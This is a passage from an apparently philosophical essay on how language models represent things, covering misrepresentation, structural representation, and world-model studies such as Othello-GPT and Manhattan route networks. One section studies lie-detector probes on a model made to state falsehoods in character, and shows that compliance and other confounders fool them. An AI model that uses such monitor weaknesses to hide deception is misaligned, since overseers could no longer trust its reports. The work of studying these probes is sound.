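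*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the right value in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. The paper interprets this as information that is present but unused. But a probe's success doesn't establish that the model ever treated the value as the answer.

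In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), a user includes a false claim in a routine request, and the model can complete the request without correcting it. The model's internal states at the claim, and how unexpected the words were to it, were much the same whether or not it corrected the user. The study concludes that the model registers the error but fails when selecting a response. However, unexpected words aren't always false, so their unexpectedness can't show by itself that the model represented the claim as false.

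A state can also be wrong when the output is right. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) found that middle layers briefly preferred a wrong answer before late layers restored the right one. It tested this by transplanting a middle-layer activation into a neutral prompt, and the model then produced the wrong answer. The size of the temporary shift toward the wrong answer also predicted which questions the model would get wrong after it was compressed by removing or simplifying layers. Harding's test would find no misrepresentation in the intact model, since correcting the middle layers can't improve an output that is already right, but it might find misrepresentation in the compressed model.

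Finally, the model may have no relevant state. For obscure facts, such as the year of the University of San Diego's founding, *The Alignment Paradox* found that the true answer never ranked among the top 50 at any layer. It attributes the model's confident answer to a plausible guess from associated words. Intervening won't distinguish a missing state from a wrong one. Moving an activation to the right cluster can change the reply, as in *The Shape of Wisdom*, but it could do so even for a fact the model never learned. A better test is whether the activations vary with the true answer across many questions of the same kind. If they don't vary with founding years in general, the model doesn't represent founding years, so it isn't misrepresenting this university's.

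### Lie detectors that detect something else

Truth probes could distinguish these cases more directly. If a probe classifies a model's activations as "false" while the model makes a false statement, the model apparently has a correct internal state that it overrode. But this only works if the probe detects truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein found early evidence against this: truth probes failed on negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions their conclusion and hypothesises that the language model matters more than the probe. It tests this by training probes on affirmative statements and applying them to negated ones, in models of increasing ability.

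Role-play, like negation, is an obstacle for these probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, in cases where the ordinary assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to deceive, so a falsehood that the character sincerely believes is still a lie.

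In the original replies, the prompt alone gives away which answers are false. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples in which false answers earn points, so a false answer becomes the more probable one.
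- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the model must answer in square brackets, and the choices are the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]".

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The scores are AUROCs, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

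| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
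| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Simple statements, plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes did worse than chance on the compliance test. The exception, in the fifth row, was unreliable on other tests, and its scores were completely reversed on persona belief. The probe in the first row ranked most answers by whether they followed the instruction, even though it was trained on both affirmative and negated statements. In the probes' training data, true answers also tended to follow instructions, so nothing in training separated truth from obedience. The disjunction problem therefore arises for the probe as well as for the model. A probe that scores a flat-earther's answer as true may have detected a false representation in the model, or it may have detected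 that the answer suits the prompt.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added questions that the model is told to answer wrongly to its training data, so that truth and obedience conflict there. Its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore not surprising, but it also scored 0.976 on the characters, which it wasn't trained on. This suggests that Llama's activations still distinguish what the assistant would call true while the model plays someone who disagrees. That fits the idea of a correct state that the role overrides, but the evidence comes only from decoding. Tiwari and colleagues found in Gemma that only part of what a truth probe reads affects the answer.

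Von Klinski and colleagues expect there are more confounders. On another Google model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have confounded the probe.

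## Representation by shared structure

A street map of Toronto can represent the city even though no mark on it responds to anything. It is useful because places that are close together on the map are close together in the city. Theories based on information or function mostly concern one state at a time, such as a unit whose activation is high for plural subjects. Theories of structural representation concern whether relations among a set of states mirror relations among other things. Such mirroring is called a structural correspondence.

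### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose a language model's activations for the month names lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane of its activation space. January is at (1, 0) and each later month is 30° further round, so February is at (0.87, 0.5), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and December at (0.87, −0.5). Neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, and all other pairs are at least 1 apart.

Let X be the set of points, and let R be the relation of being 0.52 apart. Let Y be the set of months, and let S be the relation of coming directly before or after, counting December as directly before January. As Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, defines the term, a function f from X to Y is a homomorphism if, for all points x₁ and x₂,

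R(x₁, x₂) if and only if S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

An isomorphism is a homomorphism that pairs the elements of two structures one to one. The function that takes each point to its month is an isomorphism, with exactly one point for each month. It preserves the adjacency of December and January, whose points are 0.52 apart, like those of any other neighbouring months. If the points lay along a straight line, the points for December and January would be at opposite ends and the function would no longer be an isomorphism.

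In a real network, "March" gives a slightly different activation in each sentence. Suppose that each month has many points, all within 5° of its place on the circle, and that two points count as neighbours if they are between 20° and 40° apart. The mapping from points to months is still a homomorphism, but it is no longer an isomorphism, because many points map to each month. Mallory used to define structural representation by a partial isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing between parts of two structures. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it rules out several vehicles for one content.

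Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026), reaches the same conclusion by mapping in the other direction, from things in the world to vehicles. If the liquid in a thermometer moves in one-degree steps, it has only 101 heights for all the temperatures from 0°C to 100°C. Temperatures such as 23.2°C and 23.4°C therefore share a height, so the mapping cannot be an isomorphism. Maley requires only that a higher temperature never gives a lower column, which lets two thermometers represent the same temperatures at different resolutions.

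### Resemblance between relations

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations between thoughts resemble the relations between the things they represent. Whatever happens in the mind when someone thinks of a square should be more like what happens for a rectangle than what happens for a taste, but it needn't be square itself. This avoids an obvious difficulty with the older idea that thoughts resemble the things they represent, since a thought about a red tomato isn't red.

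In 1991, the philosopher Chris Swoyer gave a general definition of structural representation, in which the pattern of relations among the parts of the representation mirrors the pattern among the parts of the thing represented. Swoyer was interested in what he called surrogative reasoning, or learning about something by working on its stand-in. For example, a builder can measure two planks and add the numbers to learn how long the planks would be end to end, without moving them.

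In his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Robert Cummins based the content of a representation on isomorphism alone. He explained error by distinguishing the content from the target, which is whatever a system applies the representation to on a given occasion. On this view, Yetman's map of Toronto, which has correct highways and wrong side streets, is an accurate map of some other layout, and the error comes from applying it to Toronto. This makes error easy to explain, but a theory still needs an account of what makes Toronto the target.

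Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) thought isomorphism was too strict and allowed a correspondence that preserves only some of the relations. They also required the relations among the vehicles to be physical, such as distances or strengths of connection. Williams notes that they didn't think the resemblance was enough unless something in the system interpreted it.

### Place cells

The standard example in the brain is the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so they tend to fire together. The relation "tends to fire together" among cells therefore mirrors the relation "is close to" among places.

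Maley describes nearby place cells as representing nearby locations. This is true if "nearby" cells are closely connected ones, but cells that sit side by side in the tissue may represent distant places. The shared structure is in the connections, which the network's activity follows.

Williams reports several models in which an animal plans a route by running this network offline (without moving). As a simplified example, suppose a rat's nest connects to food by two routes, one through place A and a longer one through B and then C. Activity starts in the cell for the food and spreads along the connections, reaching A and C after one step and B and the nest after two. It reaches the nest through A, so the rat sets off towards A.

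Now suppose the cells for A and the food are strongly connected even though a wall separates the two places. The rat will set off towards A and get stuck. Each cell may still indicate its own location perfectly, so a probe would detect no error. The rat's error comes from the connection between the two cells, which doesn't match the relation between the two places.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman published an objection that threatens any theory based on structure alone. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not what it is like in itself. He meant, roughly, that some relation among physical things has the same structure as a relation among our perceptions. Newman replied that such a relation exists among any collection of things, as long as there are enough of them.

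The months show why. Take twelve activations for unrelated words, scattered about the space with no pattern. Pair them with the months in any order, with "spoon" for January, "gravel" for February and so on. Now define a relation T, which holds between two of these points exactly when their months are neighbours:

T(x₁, x₂) if and only if S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

This is the definition of a homomorphism, and since f pairs each point with a different month, it is also an isomorphism. In mathematics, a relation is any set of pairs, so every way of choosing pairs from the twelve points gives a relation. There are 12!/24, or about 20 million, different ways to join the points in a ring. The claim that an isomorphism exists therefore implies only that there are at least twelve points. If the points do lie on a circle, the same argument shows that they are isomorphic to any twelve objects, given a suitable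 choice of relation on those objects.

Newman considered the reply that only real relations count, not made-up ones. He argued that Russell couldn't give this reply, because someone who knows only the structure of the world can't tell which of its relations are real. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Researchers who study networks have an advantage over Russell because they can measure distances between activations. Maley excludes stipulated relations. In his example, someone maps 0°C to a column height of 12 cm, 1°C to 44 cm and 2°C to 5 cm, then defines an ordering of heights that makes the mapping a homomorphism. Maley denies that this is a structural representation, because the ordering has nothing to do with which column is taller. He counts only the orderings that magnitudes already have, such as hotter and colder or taller and shorter. The words "spoon" and "gravel" fail this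 standard because the distances between their activations don't form a ring.

Requiring the shared relations to be natural ones helps less in a large activation space. A weighted sum of BERT's 768 activation values has 768 adjustable weights, while giving twelve points particular values imposes only twelve conditions. So a researcher can assign twelve unrelated words, such as "spoon" and "gravel", to the months and, unless their activations lie in some special arrangement, find a direction that puts them in calendar order. Two such directions can place the words exactly on a circle, and distance within that plane is a natural relation. Finding the months on a circle is therefore weak evidence of shared structure if the researcher used all twelve to choose the plane. The evidence is stronger if a plane fitted to eight months also puts the other four in their correct positions.

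Even natural relations can match by chance. Williams imagines that distances between points in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A true circle of months is also ambiguous, because it has 24 isomorphisms to the months, obtained by rotating it through multiples of 30° or reflecting it, and its points correspond just as well to the hours on a clock face.

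### Requiring the correspondence to be exploited

According to Artiga (2026), defenders of structural representation want the notion to identify processes that are hard to explain without representations. Structural correspondence alone can't do this, because almost anything has it with almost anything else. They therefore add that the system must use, or exploit, the correspondence to perform some task.

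Shea defines structural representation as a case in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things they stand for. Williams divides Shea's notion of exploitation into two questions. The first is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the relation between the vehicles. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues might mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue. The second is whether the system's success, as defined by Shea's account of task functions, depends on the correspondence with a particular outside structure. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but even if the brain is sensitive to the distances between its states, it doesn't exploit the match, because the frog's success has nothing to do with the asteroids.

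Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) state the requirement in terms of intervention. The similarity between the vehicle and its target is causally relevant if increasing or decreasing it, while other things stay the same, would make the system more or less successful. The place-cell example meets this requirement, since a false connection between A and the food would spoil the rat's route.

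Lee and Calder (2023) offer three conditions, which Williams quotes as a summary of what most of these theorists accept:

- The system undertakes some task, such as getting to a certain place.
- The outcome depends on a mechanism, one component of which structurally resembles things relevant to the task.
- Success depends on how closely the component resembles those things.

These conditions also reduce the ambiguity of the circle. If a model uses the circle to answer questions about dates, its success depends on how well the points match the calendar, not a clock face. But the conditions don't immediately exclude everything else that varies with the calendar, such as how often the names of two months occur together in text.

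Requiring that the brain use a correspondence rules out some that neuroscientists have measured carefully. In the first visual area of the cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley reports Artiga's point that this layout may be a by-product of saving energy as the brain develops. If later areas never use the positions of the neurons, the layout doesn't represent anything, even though it looks more like a map than most things in the brain.

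### Relations between activations in a network

Mallory argues that transformers are so powerful partly because they have an operation for exploiting relations between activations. The operation is the dot product, which attention uses to compare queries with keys. For two points on the circle of months, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0.5 for months two apart and −1 for opposite months.

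Suppose a user lists meetings in January, April and July and asks which is closest to February, and the model uses the month activations themselves as queries and keys. February's dot products with the three months are 0.87, 0.5 and −0.87. If attention multiplies these scores by 4 before turning them into weights, January gets 81% of the weight, April 19% and July less than 0.1%, so the model retrieves the January meeting.

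If January and April swapped positions on the circle and the model still wrote the right name for each point, its activations would carry as much information about the months as before, and a newly trained probe would be as accurate. But February would be closer to April's point than to January's, so the model would retrieve the April meeting. The original answer depended on a relation between two activations, and it was right because that relation matched the calendar. Shea's account and Lee and Calder's conditions both require this.

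Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a single hidden state. By the time such a network reaches "February", it has compressed "January" into that state along with everything else it has read. Mallory finds no operation in the network that compares the two words' activations, and so nothing that could make the distance between those activations represent anything.

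A recurrent network has no built-in operation for comparing the activations of different words, but it might learn to compare them. If one unit of the hidden state holds a value a, and the next word supplies a value b, two units can compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is the distance between a and b. Feedforward layers in a transformer can do the same, and Williams thinks some comparisons may take place there rather than in attention. An attention head can also ignore the plane that contains the circle, because its weights determine which parts of an activation enter the dot product. Attention makes relations between activations easy to use, but this doesn't show that the network uses them, a point Baker and colleagues make about information in general.

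### Mallory and Maley on format

A format is a way of organising vehicles, the things that carry content. Digital and analogue clocks, for example, represent the time in different formats. Mallory thinks language models have several formats. Some vehicles are nominal, such as the numbers that some methods use to label tokens, where 4,512 might be "March" and 4,513 "banana". Others are analogue, meaning that their structure as a system mirrors what they represent. Mallory counts an analogue format as structural representation only when some computation uses the relations between the vehicles.

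Maley argues that analogue and structural representation are the same. People think they differ because the usual example of an analogue representation, the thermometer, varies in one dimension, while the usual example of a structural one, the map, varies in several. A greyscale photograph has features of both. Positions in the photograph mirror positions in the scene, and the shade of grey at each position mirrors the amount of light there. A thermometer works the same way, with times in place of positions. According to Maley, Shea counts maps but not thermometers as structural representations, and Maley sees no principled reason for the distinction.

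Mallory replies that the number of dimensions does not matter. He distinguishes the dimensions in which a medium can vary from the dimensions that computations respond to. The month activations might differ in their distance from the centre of the circle as well as in their angle. If no computation responds to the distance, it adds a dimension to the medium but not to the format. Shea also separates organisation from structural representation. He calls a set of vehicles organised if similar vehicles have similar contents, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers. This can make useful computations such as addition possible without amounting to structural representation.

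Maley sees no reason to classify a representation by what a machine does with it. An anemometer and a wartime bombsight both represent wind speed by a magnitude, although the anemometer only adds up its rotations and the bombsight puts its setting through several thousand moving parts. A photograph is a representation even though it isn't part of any mechanism.

Much of this dispute is over terminology, because Maley agrees that preserved structure isn't enough to make something a representation. He classifies representations and leaves the question of what makes something a representation to other theories. Mallory's distinction matters more for that question. A thermometer's relations have a user even when no mechanism processes them, because people designed it and read its height. Nobody designed the circle of months, and only later layers use it, so the distances between its points have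 no content unless those layers respond to them.

Maley's view also raises the question of how little structure is enough. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro imagine a spring scale that measures weight continuously, then in steps of one gram, then two, and so on, until it has a single step at 100 kg and merely detects heavy things. They conclude that detectors are structural representations of very low resolution. Maley accepts this for some detectors but not all. For example, a supermarket conveyor belt might stop when a carton interrupts a beam of light, and refining this detector's steps could not make it graded. The philosopher Morgan goes further than Nirshberg and Shapiro and denies any distinction between structural representations and states that merely respond to things.

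### Using the relation or using the points

A network could have a perfect circle of months and use only its individual points. Suppose that two networks have the task of naming the next month. Network A has a separate set of weights for each month, which detects that month's point and produces the name of the next one. Network B turns every point through 30°:

x′ = 0.87x − 0.5y

y′ = 0.5x + 0.87y.

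Network B rotates each month's point by 30 degrees, which takes March, at (0.5, 0.87), to April, at (0, 1), and the same rotation works for all twelve months. Both networks answer every question correctly, and probes would find the same circle in both. But network A would work just as well with the points in any other arrangement if training had fitted its weights to them, while B depends on the circle.

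Intervening on the networks can distinguish A from B. Changing B's rotation from 30° to 60° makes every answer a month late. Damaging A's weights for March affects only its answer for the month after March. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in real language models that step through months, days and numbers. But they traced this ability to features that repeat every ten steps, so the mechanism isn't simply a rotation through twelve positions.

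Theorists disagree about whether A's circle is a structural representation. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* contrasts Shea's definition with an older one by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. Gallistel requires relations among the things represented to have matching relations among their representatives, but the matching relations don't have to represent anything themselves. A's circle qualifies on Gallistel's definition but not on Shea's. Since A would succeed without the circle, Shea's definition fits better with the demand that representations help explain behaviour.

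Lee and Calder's conditions can give a third answer. Suppose A has to estimate the average temperature in each month, and noise sometimes pushes an activation into a neighbour's region. On the circle, the network will sometimes mistake March for April and be a few degrees off. If the points were scrambled, it might mistake March for September and be much further off. A's success therefore depends on how closely the arrangement matches the calendar, as the third condition requires, even though A never compares two points. Mallory mentions this protection against noise as an advantage of analogue formats, but denies that it makes them structural representations. The third condition would agree with Mallory and Shea only if it specified that success depends on the resemblance because later processing responds to the relation.

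Causal sensitivity also needs a qualification, or Newman's objection returns. A later layer could memorise the twelve pairs of the made-up relation T and respond to any of them, such as "spoon" with "gravel". It would then be sensitive to T in a sense, but only by recognising the words. A dot product, by contrast, gives the distance between any two points in a single operation, including pairs that never occurred in training. We could reasonably require that the processing detect the relation in new cases too. Exploitation then becomes a matter of degree, because an operation can extend to many new pairs or only a few.

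The vector arithmetic that some researchers report in language models is a borderline case. Williams describes an experiment in which adding one fixed vector to the activations for different countries often moved a model towards naming their capitals. The same operation works for many countries, so it isn't a list of memorised pairs, but it takes in only one activation at a time and adds the same vector to each. Williams speculates that the model may compute the offset between "France" and "Paris" in the prompt and apply it to "Poland". The relation between two activations would then be an input to the computation. An experimenter could test this by changing the activation for "Paris" while leaving those for "France" and "Poland" alone. If the model computes the offset, its answer about Poland should shift by the same amount in the same direction.

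## Evidence for world models inside networks

Researchers often say that a network has a world model when they find a structure inside it that mirrors a game board or a map. The term has no settled definition, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) mentions heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) take their definition from cognitive science, where a world model is a structure-preserving causal abstraction of real-world entities and processes. Williams quotes the published version, which defines world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of entities, relations and processes.

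Anyone who claims to have found a world model therefore has to show that relations among the network's internal states match relations in the domain, and that the network's behaviour depends on this match. A match alone is weak evidence, since almost any structure matches almost any other under some mapping. Experiments can also find that many partial rules together produce mostly right answers, although no single structure matches the whole domain.

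### A board learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on several other squares, and one move can change many squares at once.

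In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which start out filled. Nothing in the input showed that there was a board, that C4 is next to B4 or that discs change colour. They trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing.

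On new games, the random-game network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. It can't have memorised the test games, though it may have seen some of the same positions reached by different orders of moves.

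They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% or more for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 25% or more for an untrained network. Training had therefore put the state of the board into a format that a fairly simple non-linear decoder could read.

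To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a board with one square changed, for example from white to black. They did this by gradient descent on the activation x itself, leaving the weights alone:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss on the altered board and α is a step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit and can partly undo it.

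After the edit, the network's N highest-ranked moves should be the N moves that are legal on the altered board. Each wrong move counts as two errors, since it also keeps out a right one. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. With the edit, they averaged 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

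This is strong evidence of use, because the edit had to produce a particular set of moves, not just different ones. The unreachable boards are especially strong evidence because no game in the training data could have paired such a board with its legal moves. The later layers must therefore apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the activations encode. The result also makes the match precise. If f(x) is the board that the probe reads from activation x, then the network nearly always ranks a move among its top N if and only if the move is legal on f(x).

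A legal move in Othello depends on how the discs along a line are related, so Othello-GPT would get the moves wrong if it handled each square separately. One could still object that it has 64 separate indicators, one per square, and no map. Li and colleagues found that the probe's weights for neighbouring squares tend to lie near each other, in a distorted version of the board's grid, but the edits don't test whether the network relies on this arrangement. The relations between discs may be in how the later layers combine the squares, and not in the distances between activations.

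### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had used the wrong labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, and these classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached only 75%.

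Linear probes fail on colour for the same reason as in the example where a subject is plural exactly when units a and b differ. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. The 75% accuracy also makes sense, because about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time.

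Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler edit was enough when each square was labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". They added a multiple of the probe's direction for one of these labels to the activation at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Sutter and colleagues' proof implies that success with an arbitrarily complex mapping is uninformative, but using one fixed direction for each state of each square leaves an experimenter much less room to fit the result.

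Yildirim and Paul's definition covers processes as well as states, and Nanda and colleagues found some evidence of processes. A linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions mostly changed to fit a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

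But Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the 30th move onward, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable first. They saw the same trend when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so they suggest that the network may also use simpler rules, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by discs. Editing the internal board still worked at this stage, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network trained on random games uses an internal state that matches the board, and probably some shortcuts as well.

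Yildirim and Paul accept Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting the next token can recover the process behind a text, but doubt that the result extends to ordinary language. The network was trained on millions of games from a small domain. Its tokens also matched the squares of the board one to one, whereas no fixed list of tokens matches the objects that people write about.

### Colours in models trained on ordinary text

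Colour is a convenient test for language models because psychologists have already measured its structure. CIELAB, a standard system of three coordinates, places colours so that the distances between them reflect how different they look to people. According to Williams, Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave BERT and two similar models prompts containing colour words and recorded the activations. For each pair of words, such as "violet" and "turquoise", they compared the similarity of the activations with the distance between the colours in CIELAB. The two measures matched to a modest but statistically significant degree.

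Yildirim and Paul call the correlation, roughly 0.2, underwhelming. They had expected colour to be an easy case, because its structure is just distances in three dimensions and there is presumably plenty of text about it. They expect the match to improve in larger models, but think a weak result for colour is a bad sign for harder subjects such as how objects move.

Because Abdou and colleagues' comparison only measures distances, it is evidence of a weak match and leaves its use open.

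### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They worked with language models that already existed, mainly Meta's Llama-2 in three sizes, and trained only the probes. (Williams describes them as training the models on text about places and dates, which would make it much less surprising to find this information inside.)

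In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models of several sizes, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. They also trained probes to predict when historical figures died, when artworks were released and when news headlines were published. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of the world's places, 86% for the United States and 36% for New York. For dates, it accounted for between 75% and 89%. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

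Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful probe might have supplied the map itself. Suppose a model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Kenya" and so on, but no information about where countries are. The probe could learn

latitude = 46 × (in France) + 0 × (in Kenya) + …,

with a term for every country. It would put every French town at 46° north, near the centre of France, and every Kenyan one on the equator. The resulting map would look fairly good, but the model would have contributed only a list of which places are in which countries.

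Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether location probes generalise by training them on all countries but one and applying them to the missing country. They scored each place by the proportion of predicted locations closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. For the largest model, the average score rose from 0.071 when the country was in the probe's training data to 0.164 when it was left out. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model encodes location and the probe memorises how to convert it to degrees, but they concede that features for larger regions could also explain the result.

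In the same test, leaving out one of New York's boroughs raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing, while leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. A list of separate labels for each century could hardly do so well on a century that was left out. The evidence for a match is better for time than for space, and better for the world than for one city.

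There is less evidence that the models use the information the probes find. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights line up with the probes' directions, and found one in the smallest Llama-2 model that tracked the release dates of artworks. They fixed its activation at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19…". This was enough to change the predicted decade in all three cases. They also set individual neurons to zero and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one location neuron, these were mostly about climate classification. For another, most were phrases like "one of the oldest cities in", which should continue with "Europe".

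These neurons do affect what the model writes about places and dates. But the model could use the activation for each place separately and never use the relations between them, like the network that names the next month with separate weights for each month. A better test would be to move the activation for Marseille north of the one for Paris, then ask the model which city is further north, which is closer to London, and which way to travel from one to the other. If the model uses the relations between places, its answers should change together. Gurnee and Tegmark have shown that the activations match real places and dates and that the model makes some use of them individually, but they only conjecture that these features belong to a more comprehensive causal model.

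### Good directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined what structure a network's outputs implied. They considered domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as Othello and driving in Manhattan. In the driving example, a state is the driver's current intersection and destination, and each turn leads to a new state.

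Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that allows exactly the legal next tokens in every state has recovered the whole structure. But one that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of it. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

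They therefore test longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, so some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the network should allow it after that one only.

They trained transformers on directions for trips through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances ("noisy" routes), and some from random walks. The table gives their results, where 1 is perfect:

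| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of separating continuations found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three trained networks contain information about the current location and the street layout. For new trips, 97% of the routes that the shortest-route network produced were the shortest possible. But its compression score shows that, for most pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination, it allowed different continuations after one route than after the other.

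Compression is a strict test. The same continuations are valid after two such routes, so by Vafa and colleagues' definition a pair scores 0 if even one continuation passes the threshold of 1% probability per token after one route but not the other. A network with a good map and a few small errors could therefore score badly. To check for this, they drew the street map implied by 6,400 trips from the random-walk network, resolving ambiguities in the network's favor wherever possible. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then drew a second map from trips on the true map, with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to Manhattan's, so the network's errors weren't just scattered slips.

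The difference between the networks affected their performance when they had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 10% of turns replaced, the network trained on noisy routes completed only 4% of its trips without an illegal move, down from 96%. The random-walk network completed nearly all of its trips, and still completed about half with 75% of turns replaced.

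These tests don't examine activations, so they can't locate the problem. The probe could read the current intersection from the networks' activations. But if the later layers used only the intersection and the destination, two routes to the same place with the same destination would have the same continuations. Those layers must also respond to something else in the activation, perhaps traces of the route. In the shortest-route networks, then, location is decodable, but the networks rely on a patchwork of rules that work on typical trips. The random-walk network is an intermediate case, because it distinguishes places and handles detours, but its continuations from a place can still depend on the route taken there.

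### The same tests on Othello and on language models

Vafa and colleagues also applied their two tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, which agrees with the evidence from editing its activations. The network trained on championship games treated the two openings differently in most pairs that lead to the same board, and its play broke down immediately after detours.

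Networks trained on random Othello games or random Manhattan routes learned more of the underlying structure than networks trained on expert games or shortest routes. Random sequences cover far more positions, so rules that hold only in typical positions stop lowering the loss. Expert games and shortest routes stay within a small part of the domain, where such rules work nearly as well as the real ones.

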